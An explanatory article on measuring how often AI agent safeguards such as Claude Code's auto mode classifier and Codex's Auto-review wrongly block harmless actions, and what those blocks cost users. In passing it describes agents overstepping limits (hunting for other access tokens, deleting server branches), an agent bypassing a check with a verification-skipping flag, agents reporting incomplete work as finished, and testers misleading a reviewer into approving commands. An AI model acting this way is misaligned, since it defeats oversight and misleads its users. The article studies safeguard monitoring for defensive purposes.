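# Measuring wrongful blocks of AI agent actions and what they cost users

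## How agent safeguards block actions, and when a block is wrong

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools, whereas a chatbot only returns text. An agent asked to fix a failing test opens files, edits them, runs the test and perhaps sends the result to a shared server. Each of those steps is an action, meaning one call to one tool, such as a shell command, a web request, a message or a payment. Some actions destroy data, leak passwords or spend money against the user's wishes, so the companies that build agents add safeguards, which are any mechanisms that can stop an action before it runs. Safeguards also stop some harmless actions that the user wanted. These wrongful blocks waste time and leave work unfinished, and those losses may or may not outweigh the harm the safeguard prevents.

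Most of the public evidence comes from coding agents, which often run on programmers' machines with the programmers' own access rights. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, and OpenAI, which makes Codex, have both described their safeguards in detail. Both companies sell what they describe, which matters little for their descriptions of how the safeguards fit together but much more for any figures on how well the safeguards work.

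### Ways to stop an action

The simplest safeguard is a fixed rule that matches the text of a command or the name of a tool. A programmer can write a rule that refuses every command beginning with `git push` or always allows the project's test command. Fixed rules are fast and predictable, but they match only a command's wording, not its effects. A rule that allows every command beginning with `python` allows whatever a Python script can do, which is nearly everything.

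A sandbox uses the operating system to confine an agent's commands to certain folders and network addresses. Any command that reaches outside them fails. The limits apply whether or not a command is harmful, so a sandbox can block a harmless download as well as data theft. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes filesystem and network limits that the user controls.

A permission prompt pauses the agent and asks the user for approval. Prompts can be very frequent. Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, users there had to approve nearly every command, including reads, or give the agent full access.

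The remaining kinds of safeguard rely on AI models. A classifier labels each proposed action as block or allow. A reviewing agent is a second model that weighs the request against the risk and can look up information first. The two categories overlap, since the classifier in Claude Code is a general-purpose language model that reasons in writing about the harder cases.

### Claude Code's auto mode

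In its older Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In Auto mode, a classifier makes those decisions instead. By November 2026, Auto mode was the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. According to Anthropic's documentation, it checks each action against a fixed sequence of steps, and the first step that matches decides the outcome.

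Claude Code checks the user's own rules first. With a few exceptions, an action that matches an allow, ask or deny rule resolves immediately. When Claude Code enters auto mode, it suspends allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as blanket shell access, because they would keep the commands that could do the most damage from ever reaching the classifier.

Next, Claude Code automatically approves read-only actions and edits to files inside the project folder. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the user can review these edits through version control, the system that records every change to the code. Automatic approval does not cover some sensitive locations inside the folder, such as the one that holds the version-control records.

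Almost everything else goes to a two-stage classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, and edits elsewhere on the machine. The first stage is a quick yes-or-no decision by a model told to err on the side of blocking. If it doesn't block the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the same model gets the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and the second decision is final. The second stage exists largely to undo wrongful blocks. In Anthropic's own test, it cut the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but let through a few additional dangerous actions.

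The classifier's instructions have it compare the action with a list of block rules, then a list of exceptions, then what the user asked for. The default block rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and skipping review on shared systems. The exceptions include installing software packages that the project already declares. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as an instruction.

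Anthropic also limits what the classifier receives. It gets the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This prevents the agent, or an attacker who plants instructions in a web page, from persuading the classifier to allow an action. It also leaves the classifier without some relevant context. If the agent looks up a job on a computing cluster and then cancels it by its identifier, the classifier can't tell whether the identifier came from the lookup or was made up.

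Anthropic also tried showing the classifier different parts of the transcript. Adding the agent's messages and the tool output made it worse on a test set of overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user approved while honestly trying to help. Removing the user's messages gave the lowest miss rate of any arrangement, but it made the classifier block actions that users had plainly asked for.

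### Codex's Auto-review

By default, Codex runs in a sandbox where the agent can read files, edit files in the project folder and run local commands there, with network access turned off. Actions within these limits run without review. When the agent needs to go beyond them, it submits a request, which Auto-review sends to a separate reviewing agent instead of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from use inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The paper adds that actions that cross the sandbox boundary are often mundane network calls or simple scripts, so the reviewer mostly handles harmless requests.

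According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the reviewer's decision depends on both an action's risk and whether it is permitted. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead where the policy allows them. High-risk actions need enough authorisation from the user and no rule against them. The reviewer blocks critical-risk actions regardless of what the user said. Under the policy, it checks for risks including data leaks, searches for passwords, lasting damage to security settings, and destructive actions.

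Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and tool outputs, though not its private reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer can also run read-only checks to fill gaps, but rarely does. The extra information gives it a better chance of establishing that a risky-looking action is fine, but also exposes it to more text that an attacker or an overeager agent could have shaped. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled it into approving commands.

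When either product denies an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent can then look for a safer approach. The user can also approve the blocked action so the agent can retry it.

### Four outcomes and four rates

An action is harmful or harmless, and the safeguard blocks it or allows it.

| | Safeguard blocks it | Safeguard allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | Prevented harm | Miss (residual harm) |
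| Harmless action | Wrongful block (false positive) | Normal work |

A safeguard's false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Its miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its catch rate is the share it blocks. Reviewed actions are those that reach the safeguard's decision step, and the base rate is the share of them that are harmful. Precision is the share of blocked actions that are harmful.

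The false positive rate and the miss rate belong to the safeguard. Precision depends on the traffic as well. With base rate *b*, miss rate *m* and false positive rate *f*,

precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*].

A safeguard with a low false positive rate can still be wrong in most of its blocks if harmful actions are rare. Suppose a safeguard misses 20% of harmful actions and blocks 0.5% of harmless ones, and it checks 100,000 actions. If 1% of them are harmful, it blocks 800 harmful actions and 495 harmless ones, so its precision, the share of blocks that are correct, is about 62%. If only 0.1% are harmful, it blocks 80 harmful actions and about 500 harmless ones, and its precision falls to about 14%.

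The choice of denominator needs the same care. In OpenAI's snapshot, the block rate would be about fourteen times higher as a share of the 720 reviewed actions than as a share of all 10,000 actions.

### When a block is wrongful

The table assumes that someone can tell harmful actions from harmless ones, but the command alone is rarely enough to do so. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that keeps an operation and its arguments fixed and changes only the evidence of permission. For example, a customer-service agent may issue a refund while it holds an active delegation, but not after the company has revoked it. Each of the fifty scenarios has two permitted and two forbidden versions, so a safeguard that blocks every refund gets half the versions of a refund scenario wrong.

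A wrongful block can be defined as one that stops a harmless action the user had authorised or would have authorised. An action can be irreversible and still harmless, such as deleting a file that the user owns and wants gone. The user's permission alone does not make a block wrongful, because users can approve actions that harm other people.

An action can also be harmless but unauthorized. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching the machine for other access tokens. The search might have done no damage, but the user had not agreed to it and might well have refused. If so, the block was not wrongful. Such actions don't fit neatly into the four-way table, and labeling them "harmless" raises the measured false positive rate.

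A safeguard cannot observe whether a user "would have authorised" an action. A block can therefore be reasonable on the available evidence and still be wrongful, because a user who would have said yes loses something when the safeguard refuses. Anthropic's strict standard treats silence as refusal, so it produces some of these blocks by design. People mostly agree about permission when it is in writing. The three security specialists who labelled the benchmark were unanimous on 186 of its 200 cases, but real sessions seldom contain permission that explicit.

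Wrongful blocks also differ in their cause. Some happen because the safeguard misunderstands what a command does, overlooks permission the user gave, or lacks a fact it needs. For example, Claude Code's classifier blocks a forced deletion whose target is a variable that the conversation never defines, because it cannot tell what would be deleted. The block clears once the agent writes out the actual path. Other blocks involve no judgement, because both products stop an action when the check itself fails or times out. Jing and colleagues found that one small open model, when required to give detailed findings in its reviews, left 117 to 124 of 160 requests without a usable decision. Anyone who counts only stopped actions would count each of these as a denial.

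In other cases the safeguard reads the action correctly but the policy is too broad. By default, auto mode trusts the working folder and the servers already linked to it, and treats everything else as external. An agent that copies sensitive records to the company's own storage may therefore be blocked under the rule against sending such data outside. A better model would not prevent this wrongful block, because the classifier applied its rule correctly. The fix is to list the company's systems as trusted, which Anthropic recommends so that the classifier "stops blocking routine internal operations". The default rules also change. Anthropic's original account gave pushing code directly to a project's main branch as an example of what they block, but the later defaults allow it. An evaluator who scores each decision against the policy in force would have marked the earlier blocks as correct.

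A permission prompt delays a harmless action until the user approves it, so it should be counted separately from a refusal. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's prompts, which suggests that most prompts interrupt harmless work, though people who have stopped paying attention also click yes. But when nobody is there to answer, a prompt can block the action. Claude Code's unattended runs start in Manual mode by default, and an action that needs approval then fails unless the user has arranged for something else to grant it.

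### "Clean up old branches"

Judging a command can depend on facts outside it, as an incident from Anthropic's log shows. Programmers keep parallel versions of a project in branches, some only on their own machine and others on a server that colleagues share. A user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic says auto mode would block this action because the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local copies.

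If the pattern also matched a branch holding a colleague's unfinished work, the block was right because it prevented real harm. If instead the user works alone, had already merged every matching branch into the main version, and wanted them off the server, the same command would have destroyed nothing of value and the user would have approved it. The block was then wrongful, although the classifier had the same text as input and its decision was just as sensible. If the branches were all merged but the user wanted to keep them on the server as a record, the block was right because the user would not have approved the deletion, even though it would have done no damage.

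If the user had named the branches and asked for their removal from the server, blocking the deletion would clearly have meant misreading the request. Anthropic requires that level of detail. To clear a block, a message has to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" is not enough. In Codex, the command would leave the sandbox and go to the reviewer, because deleting branches on a server needs the network. The reviewer could in principle check which branches the user had already merged. Even a purely local clean-up would probably need review, since the sandbox keeps the project's version-control folder read-only.

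If the classifier interpreted consent more loosely, it would spare the solo programmer a wrongful block but leave the colleague exposed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but accepted a request like "clean up the PR" (tidy a proposed set of changes) as permission to overwrite the history on the server. Anthropic's engineers tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix they found did more harm than good.

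## Counting wrongful blocks

A log of denials does not show which blocks were wrongful. In the branch clean-up, blocking the same command after the same request was right or wrong depending on whose work the branches held. To count wrongful blocks, an evaluator has to choose the traffic to measure, label a sample of the blocks, choose a denominator and report how uncertain the result is, in that order. Each choice can change the result severalfold. Two published false positive rates for Claude Code's auto mode, from March and April 2026, are 0.4% and 31.9%, and both are probably about right for the traffic they were measured on.

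### Choosing the traffic

To measure wrongful blocks in ordinary use, Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls from its own employees' Claude Code sessions. The false positive rate was 8.5% after the first stage and 0.4%, or about 40 calls, after both. Anthropic does not explain how it decided which calls were harmless. If it treated all 10,000 as harmless, the 0.4% includes any correct blocks, though there were probably few because dangerous calls are rare. For its test of misses, Anthropic could gather only 52 real overeager actions, because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session before anyone can record and label it.

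The choice of employees may matter more. They work at the company that wrote the classifier's rules, presumably on infrastructure already listed as trusted. An outside firm that hasn't filled in its trusted list yet could easily see a wrongful-block rate above 0.4%. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, pushing to one's own repositories is among the most common false positives that the list resolves.

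At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues took requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved in internal Codex sessions in March 2026. Auto-review approved 99.1% of these requests and denied the other 0.9%. The researchers do not give the sample size. Both companies were measuring a product they sell, using private traffic, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurements.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 deliberately difficult prompts asking for operations work. In these prompts, the user's aim is clear but the target, the possible damage or the level of risk is not. The agent responded with 253 actions that changed files or systems. Auto mode approved 36.8% of these automatically, as edits inside the project folder, and the classifier judged the other 160. The classifier blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions among those 160.

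BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of that paper, gives the counts behind the percentage, which are 22 wrongful blocks and 27 correct ones. Together with the published miss rate of 70.3%, these counts imply that 91 of the 160 actions were harmful and 69 harmless. In ordinary programming, almost every action is harmless. The harmless actions in this test were also unusually close to being harmful. The tasks were cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out old build files, and two of those match incidents that Anthropic says auto mode should block.

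A safeguard's false positive rate depends on the mix of harmless actions it is measured on. Running tests and deleting an unwanted branch can both be harmless, but the safeguard is far more likely to block the deletion. BestHub reports that the false positive rate was 9.2% on low-risk prompts and 34.8% on high-risk ones.

The same classifier could produce both the 0.4% and the 31.9%. Suppose it wrongly blocked 31.9% of ambiguous harmless actions and no routine ones. An overall rate of 0.4% would then mean that about 1 harmless action in 80 was ambiguous, which is plausible for people who mostly write and test code. Ji and colleagues likewise attribute the gap between their miss rate and Anthropic's to a different workload. A team that uses agents mainly to cancel jobs and restart services should expect a rate well above 0.4%.

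Rates also go out of date. The classifier that Anthropic measured in March ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic has changed it since. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company strengthened the classifier after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran synthetic attacks against it, and that the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic does not report how the changes affected harmless actions. Some changes gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public, which could reduce wrongful blocks, while others added rules, which could increase them.

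Live traffic also leaves out any action that the agent never proposes. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of agent defences, had this problem when testing auto mode. Auto mode's classifier is not available separately, so the testers wrote each test call into the system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives before the user's request) and had Claude Code propose it. The agent never issued some of the calls, so auto mode had a smaller test set than the other defences. If an agent avoids contested actions, the measured false positive rate will fall even though the safeguard has not improved. When the testers put the same instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call, so the same calls can produce very different results depending on who appears to ask for them.

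### Labelling the blocks

User overrides are the easiest labels of wrongful blocks to collect. In Claude Code, a user can open a list of recent denials and mark one for retry. In Codex, according to OpenAI, the user picks from up to ten recent denials in a conversation, and the approval covers one retry of that exact action. A user who overrides a denial almost certainly wanted the action.

Users override a wrongful block only if they notice it, care about it and are still at the keyboard. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer denied seven, and in four of those cases the agent carried on by a safer route without asking anyone. If users override only when the agent stops and asks, at most three of the seven denials could lead to an override. Claude Code's list of denials also omits blocks where the classifier gave no verdict, either because its answer was unreadable or because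 a separate safety check refused the request. Overrides therefore undercount wrongful blocks, probably by a lot. Some overrides are also mistakes, since a user in a hurry can approve an action that the safeguard was right to stop.

An evaluator can run the safeguard on past requests that users approved by hand, as OpenAI did. This method finds blocks that users wouldn't have bothered to report. But people approve almost everything, and in Anthropic's tests they approved most of the dangerous commands that the company planted. Some of the approved requests were therefore harmful, and the evaluator counts it as a mistake when the safeguard correctly blocks one.

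How much this matters depends on how common harmful requests are. Auto-review caught about 90% of the overeager actions in OpenAI's synthetic tests. If it does as well on real ones, correct denials would make up about 1% of its denials in the sample if 1 approved request in 10,000 was harmful, and about half if 1 in 200 was. Counting correct denials as wrongful can only inflate the rate, so 0.9% is best read as a ceiling on the share of harmless requests that the reviewer denied, at least for requests like those in the sample.

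A user can also appeal, by asking an administrator or the safeguard's maker to change a rule. An appeal usually comes with a reason, which makes it good evidence about that one block. But people appeal blocks that recur or cause a lot of trouble, and hardly ever one that wasted only a minute. A count of appeals is useful for finding rules that are too broad, but it can't give a rate of wrongful blocks, because nobody knows how many users didn't report theirs. Changes to settings have the same limits. When a user adds a storage server to auto mode's trusted list after several blocks, the earlier denials involving that server were probably wrongful, but users who switch to another mode instead don't provide this evidence.

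The best labels come from people reviewing a random sample of all blocks, including those without a verdict, with the full transcript. Reviewers can use evidence that the safeguard lacked, such as the output of earlier commands, and can ask users what they wanted. The sample also helps check labels that take less work to collect, such as user overrides. If reviewers find 100 wrongful blocks in the sample and users overrode ten of them, each override in the wider log represents roughly ten wrongful blocks.

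Reviewing is slow, so evaluators often use a model to do it. According to BestHub, Ji and colleagues had Claude Opus label the actions, with human checks. Claude Opus comes from the same company as the classifier it was judging, so the two may miss the same things. Jing and colleagues had a small open model label the 200 cases that their three specialists had already labelled. It gave a usable answer on 196 and disagreed with the specialists on 17. In 16 of those 17 it called a permitted request forbidden, which is about one in six of the permitted requests it judged. A judge with that bias would count many wrongful blocks as correct. A stronger model would presumably do better, but the evaluator still needs some human labels to find out which kind of error it tends to make.

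Another shortcut, treating every block during a harmless task as wrongful, can greatly overstate the number of wrongful blocks. Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026) show this with *TACT-Bench*, which simulates customer service at a shop and includes some conversations with only legitimate requests. They ran each of two guards on 1,242 of these conversations and compared every blocked call with the calls that the task authorised.

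One of the two guards, Tool-Guard, blocked something in 2.6% of the conversations. All of those blocks stopped calls the agent should not have been making, so counting every block as wrongful would have given a rate of 2.6% when the true rate was zero. The other, Policy-Guard, blocked 374 calls across 24.7% of the conversations. Of these calls, 52 were unauthorised. Another 175 were authorised calls that the guard held until the agent had completed a required step, such as getting the customer's explicit confirmation, and then let through. The remaining 147 were authorised calls that it never approved, and they occurred in 8.1% of the conversations. That is Policy-Guard's wrongful-block rate if delays are counted separately from refusals, as they should be for permission prompts.

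### Testing whether safeguards respect permission

A benchmark can also label each case as permitted or forbidden in advance, as Jing and colleagues' paired scenarios do. On their 160 test cases, 80 of each kind, two of the eight safeguards tested made no errors. Three others gave a clear answer every time but wrongly denied 8 to 15 of the permitted requests and let through 6 to 17 of the forbidden ones.

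One of the two perfect scorers on the written scenarios was GPT-OSS Safeguard, an open model from OpenAI that judges content against a written policy. A company that had tested it only on those scenarios would have expected no wrongful blocks. The researchers then gave it 1,215 requests written in formal access-control languages, where a policy engine computes the right answer. It wrongly denied 174 of the 767 permitted requests, or 23%. In one case it refused to let an employee, Diana, view an expense she had submitted. The policy lets submitters edit and lets editors view, so she had permission, but working that out took two steps.

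Requiring two reviewers to approve a request can greatly increase wrongful blocks. Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate model on the formal requests, wrongly approved one and wrongly denied ten. When Jing and colleagues also required approval from GPT-OSS Safeguard, the pair blocked the one wrongly approved request, along with 171 that Qwen3.5-27B had correctly approved.

The same study shows why a low miss rate can mislead. In one run, the small model whose detailed reviews mostly gave no usable decision let through none of the 80 forbidden requests, but also only 10 of the 80 permitted ones. It had judged only 22 of the forbidden requests to be forbidden, and the other 58 were blocked because its answers were unreadable. When the researchers forced its output into a fixed format, it let through 71 of the permitted requests and still none of the forbidden ones.

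*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varies the consequences of a command instead of the permission for it. It includes 102 tasks in which a user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Blocking the command in the safe twin is wrongful by design, although a safeguard that reads only the command cannot tell the two apart.

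Claude Code's auto mode blocked 4 of the 102 safe twins (3.9%). The researchers ran it with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so this is a test of Anthropic's rules and set-up more than of the product as sold. Wu and colleagues' own safeguard, Caper, runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace and shows the reviewing model what changed. It blocked 1.0% of the twins. The same reviewing model blocked 61.8% when it got the conversation and the command but no record of the effects. Wu and colleagues were testing their own invention, but the comparison between the two versions is fair, and it suggests that most of the wrongful blocks in the second version happened because the model lacked information about the command's effects.

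The twins also show that a false positive rate means little by itself. The guard model Qwen3Guard had the best score on the safe twins, 0%, but it also blocked nothing in the dangerous tasks. TS-Guard blocked 8.8% of the harmful commands and 8.8% of the harmless ones, so its blocks gave no information about whether a command was harmful. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) found a similar problem in guardrails that score a tool call by what influenced the agent to make it. At the strictest setting that flagged none of 96 harmless cases, the scores missed 75% of the unauthorised actions with one model and 62.5% with another.

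To measure wrongful blocks accurately, a test needs harmless cases that resemble harmful ones. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to training data, generating harmless tasks that use the same tools as the dangerous ones so that the guard does not learn to treat a tool's name as a warning sign. An evaluator who fills the harmless half of a test with file listings will get a misleadingly low rate of wrongful blocks.

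### Choosing the denominator

The seven denials in OpenAI's snapshot are 1% of the 720 reviewed actions and 0.07% of all 10,000 actions. OpenAI publishes both figures as approval rates, 99.1% for the reviewer and 99.93% for the whole system, including the sandbox.

The share of reviewed actions denied can change while the share of all actions denied stays the same. If OpenAI widened the sandbox so that 360 of the most routine requests no longer needed review, and the same seven denials remained, the first rate would nearly double, to 1.9%, while the second stayed at 0.07%. Users would see no extra denials, but anyone comparing reviewers by the first rate would conclude that Codex's had got worse.

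Ji and colleagues' 22 wrongful blocks are 14% of the 160 reviewed actions, 32% of the 69 harmless reviewed actions, and 20% of all 111 harmless actions, including the automatically approved edits. Only the 32% is a false positive rate for the classifier. In ordinary traffic, harmful actions are so rare that removing them from the denominator barely changes the percentage.

Anthropic says only that the 10,000 actions it counted were actual tool calls. If some were file reads or project edits, which never reach the classifier, the rate of wrongful blocks per reviewed action is higher than 0.4%.

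The rate also depends on the unit counted. Wu and colleagues count a twin once if the safeguard blocks its key command at least once, so their 3.9% is a share of tasks. Anthropic's 0.4% is a share of calls, and a task can contain dozens of calls. An agent that tries the same blocked command three times adds three to a count of blocks but one to a count of incidents. Counting blocks is right for judging the classifier's accuracy, but counting incidents is closer to what the user experiences, so a careful evaluator reports both.

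| Measurement | Traffic | Denominator | Basis for calling a block wrongful | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Employees' ordinary sessions | Harmless calls among 10,000 | Not published | 0.4% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | Employees' requests to leave the sandbox | Requests that users had approved; number not published | The user's approval | 0.9% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | Deliberately ambiguous operations tasks | 69 harmless actions that the classifier judged | A model's label with human checks | 31.9% |
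| Wu and colleagues, October 2026 | Tasks that run a harmless tool | 102 tasks | Harmless by design | 3.9% |

### Reporting uncertainty

A percentage from a small sample needs a range around it. Wu and colleagues use the 95% Wilson interval, a common choice that gives the true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. For about 40 blocks in 10,000 harmless calls, the interval runs from 0.3% to 0.5%. For Ji and colleagues' 22 in 69, it runs from 22% to 44%. For auto mode's 4 in 102 safe twins, it runs from 1.5% to 10%, so that test does not show a clear difference between auto mode and Caper, which had 1 in 102. Even a guardrail that flags none of 96 harmless cases could have a true rate of about 3%.

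The miss rate is less certain. Anthropic's figure of 17% comes from 52 actions, and the interval around it runs from about 9% to 30%.

These intervals assume that observations are independent, but they usually aren't. Hashemi Rad and colleagues used 17 families of attack with nine variants each. Treating the variants as independent gave a margin of 7 to 8 percentage points either way on a single assistant's failure rate. Resampling whole families, which accounts for the similarity among variants, gave a margin of about 18 points. They measured how often attacks succeed, but the same problem affects wrongful blocks. If one engineer's sessions supplied half of the 40 blocks in Anthropic's sample, the true uncertainty is much wider than 0.3% to 0.5%.

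A model's decisions also vary from one run to the next. Jing and colleagues gave a small model the same 80 permitted requests three times, changing only the random seed, and it wrongly denied 23, then 39, then 9 of them. A larger model wrongly denied six or seven each time. Wu and colleagues ran each task once, so their intervals don't account for this variation.

To measure a rate near 0.4% to within a tenth of a percentage point, an evaluator needs about 15,000 independent harmless actions. The evaluator can avoid labelling them all by hand by labelling only a sample of the blocks. They can then estimate precision from this sample and multiply the total number of blocks by the wrongful share to get the number of wrongful blocks. If harmful actions are rare, nearly all the allowed actions are harmless, so the number of reviewed actions can serve as the denominator. This method does not measure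 misses, which need a separate sample of allowed actions or a set of planted harmful ones.

### A running example

Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions with 100 reviewed actions each, or a million in total, and one action in 10,000 is harmful. The safeguard has the error rates Anthropic published in March, so it wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and catches 83% of harmful ones.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
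|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | about 4,000 | about 995,900 | 999,900 |

The safeguard makes about 4,083 blocks, of which 83 are right. Its precision is 2%, or roughly 48 wrongful blocks for every right one.

The session length and the base rate of 1 in 10,000 are assumptions, and the base rate matters most. At 1 harmful action in 1,000, precision rises to 17%, and it reaches 50% only when about 1 reviewed action in 200 is harmful. The catch rate hardly matters, because a safeguard that caught all 100 harmful actions at the same false positive rate would still have a precision of only 2.4%. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth, 0.04%, would also raise precision to 17%.

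In Ji and colleagues' test, by contrast, 27 of the classifier's 49 blocks were correct, a precision of 55%. A safeguard can therefore have a very high false positive rate but decent precision on one workload, and a low false positive rate but poor precision on another. Low precision also doesn't prove that a safeguard does more harm than good, since one correct block may prevent a loss greater than the combined harm of thousands of wrongful ones.

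If the company did not know these numbers, it could estimate them by having people review 400 of the 4,083 blocks. They would find about 392 wrongful blocks and 8 right ones. The resulting interval for precision is 1% to 4%, which means between about 3,920 and 4,040 wrongful blocks and between about 40 and 160 right ones. A sample of this size therefore gives a quite accurate count of wrongful blocks but leaves the prevented harm uncertain by a factor of four, and labelling more ordinary blocks narrows that range only slowly.

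### From actions to sessions

A rate per action understates how often users meet a wrongful block, because a session contains many actions. If each harmless action has a 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, independently of the others, a session of 100 reviewed actions has about a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.996^100). The chance is about 4% for 10 actions and 87% for 500. Anthropic's rate is uncertain, and the chance for 100 actions would be about 26% at a rate of 0.3% and 42% at 0.54%, the top of the interval.

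Vorwerck (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, reports an analysis of real sessions by a team at Gusto, a technology company that serves small businesses. The team found that roughly 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included an auto mode denial. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks. The figure supports neither conclusion because it counts correct and wrongful blocks together. It does show that at most about 10% of those transcripts contain a wrongful denial by the classifier.

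That is well below 33%, and Gusto's shorter sessions may be one reason. At 0.4% per action, a session with about 26 reviewed actions has a 10% chance of a wrongful block, and one Gusto engineer describes working in twenty-minute bursts. Gusto's engineers may also do more routine work than Anthropic's, or the classifier may have improved between March and the summer. If some of the transcripts came from sessions in other modes, the share among auto mode sessions is higher than 10%.

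The gap could also arise if wrongful blocks cluster, as they probably do. A classifier that lacks information about a company's storage server will block every attempt to write to it, in every session that uses it, but won't affect other sessions. Anthropic tells users that repeated denials for the same destination usually mean the classifier is missing context. Hashemi Rad and colleagues found some clustering even in short customer-service conversations, 101 of which contained all 147 of Policy-Guard's wrongful refusals.

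In the running example, 4,000 wrongful blocks that occurred independently would affect about 3,300 sessions, nearly all of them once or twice. If the blocks came four to a session, they would affect 1,000 sessions, or 10%. The false positive rate would be the same in both cases.

Bunching also affects whether the agent keeps going. Claude Code stops and turns to the user after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. If wrongful blocks were independent, three in a row would happen about once in 160,000 sessions of this length. A company that sees harmless sessions halt after three straight denials with any regularity can therefore conclude that its wrongful blocks share a cause.

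## What a wrongful block does to the task

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test and share the test report with the team. The agent fixes the test and tries to upload the report to the company's storage server. Nobody has listed that server as trusted, so the safeguard blocks the upload. The upload would have harmed no one and the user would have approved it, so the block is wrongful. How much the user loses depends on what the agent does next.

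### Five ways the task can end

After a wrongful block, the agent can recover, which means reaching the user's goal another way without asking the user. If it was blocked from uploading a report, it might commit the report to the branch it is working on, where the team can read it. This takes a few extra actions. The agent can also stop and ask, and the user might approve the upload a minute later or not see the question until the next morning. If the agent instead keeps trying to upload the report with other tools, it can reach the safeguard's limit on repeated denials, which halts the session.

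The task can also fail openly, with the agent telling the user that it fixed the test but couldn't share the report. Often the worst outcome is a poorer result that the agent presents as finished. For example, it might leave the report on the user's own machine and say the report is ready. The team then never gets the report, even though nothing in the session looks like a failure.

| How the task ends | What to log |
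|---|---|
| Recovery by another route | Extra actions, tokens and time between the block and the next useful step; whether the final result still meets the request |
| Question to the user | When the agent asked, when the user answered and how; whether the agent had other work to do in the meantime |
| Halted session | Which limit stopped it, how much of the task was complete, and whether anyone resumed it |
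| Failed task | Which part of the request is missing, the first block in the session, and the result of the same task without the safeguard |
| Worse result reported as finished | A check of the result that does not rely on the agent's account; whether the agent's final message mentions the block |

Each block also needs an identifier linking it to later attempts at the same action, so an evaluator can follow one incident through several tries.

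The log should also separate recovery from circumvention. An agent recovers if it shares the report by committing it to the branch, which the safeguard permits, but it circumvents the block if it sends the report to the same server through a script that hides the address. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that retried a deployment command with a flag that skips verification after the command failed a check. An evaluator who records only "blocked, then succeeded" would count that as a recovery. Auto mode's denials include an instruction not to work around the block.

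### Does a false positive cost "a single retry"?

Anthropic says that a false positive in auto mode "costs a single retry". It argues that even a 0.4% rate would be a serious problem for long tasks if every wrongful block ended the session, but that the agent instead reconsiders after a denial and usually finds another way to proceed. Anthropic gives no figures for how often that happens, and it sells the product, so the claim needs testing against other data.

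OpenAI's snapshot is the closest thing to a direct test. After its seven denials, the agent continued by a safer route four times and stopped for the user three times. That fits "usually", but with only seven cases the true recovery rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 84%.

The seven also include an unknown number of rightful denials, which may be easier to recover from. An agent denied a needlessly risky command often has a safer one available, but a wrongful block stops an action that was already harmless, so there may be no milder version to try.

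At the snapshot's recovery rate, the company with 4,000 wrongful blocks in 10,000 sessions would see agents recover from about 2,300 of them and interrupt users for the other 1,700. Given the range on that rate, the number of interruptions could be anywhere from about 600 to 3,000.

Claude Code's limit of three denials in a row or twenty in total can make a wrongful block much more disruptive, especially in an unattended run, where reaching the limit ends the process because there is no user to ask. How often a wrongful block leads to this depends on how closely the retries resemble the first attempt. If each retry had only the usual 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, about one wrongful block in 60,000 would lead to three in a row. If the cause persists and each retry has a 50% chance of being blocked again, one in four would.

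The limit of twenty blocks includes those the agent recovered from. At a wrongful block rate of 0.4%, a run of 5,000 reviewed actions would have about twenty wrongful blocks, so an unattended run of that length would have roughly an even chance of being terminated, even if the agent recovered every time.

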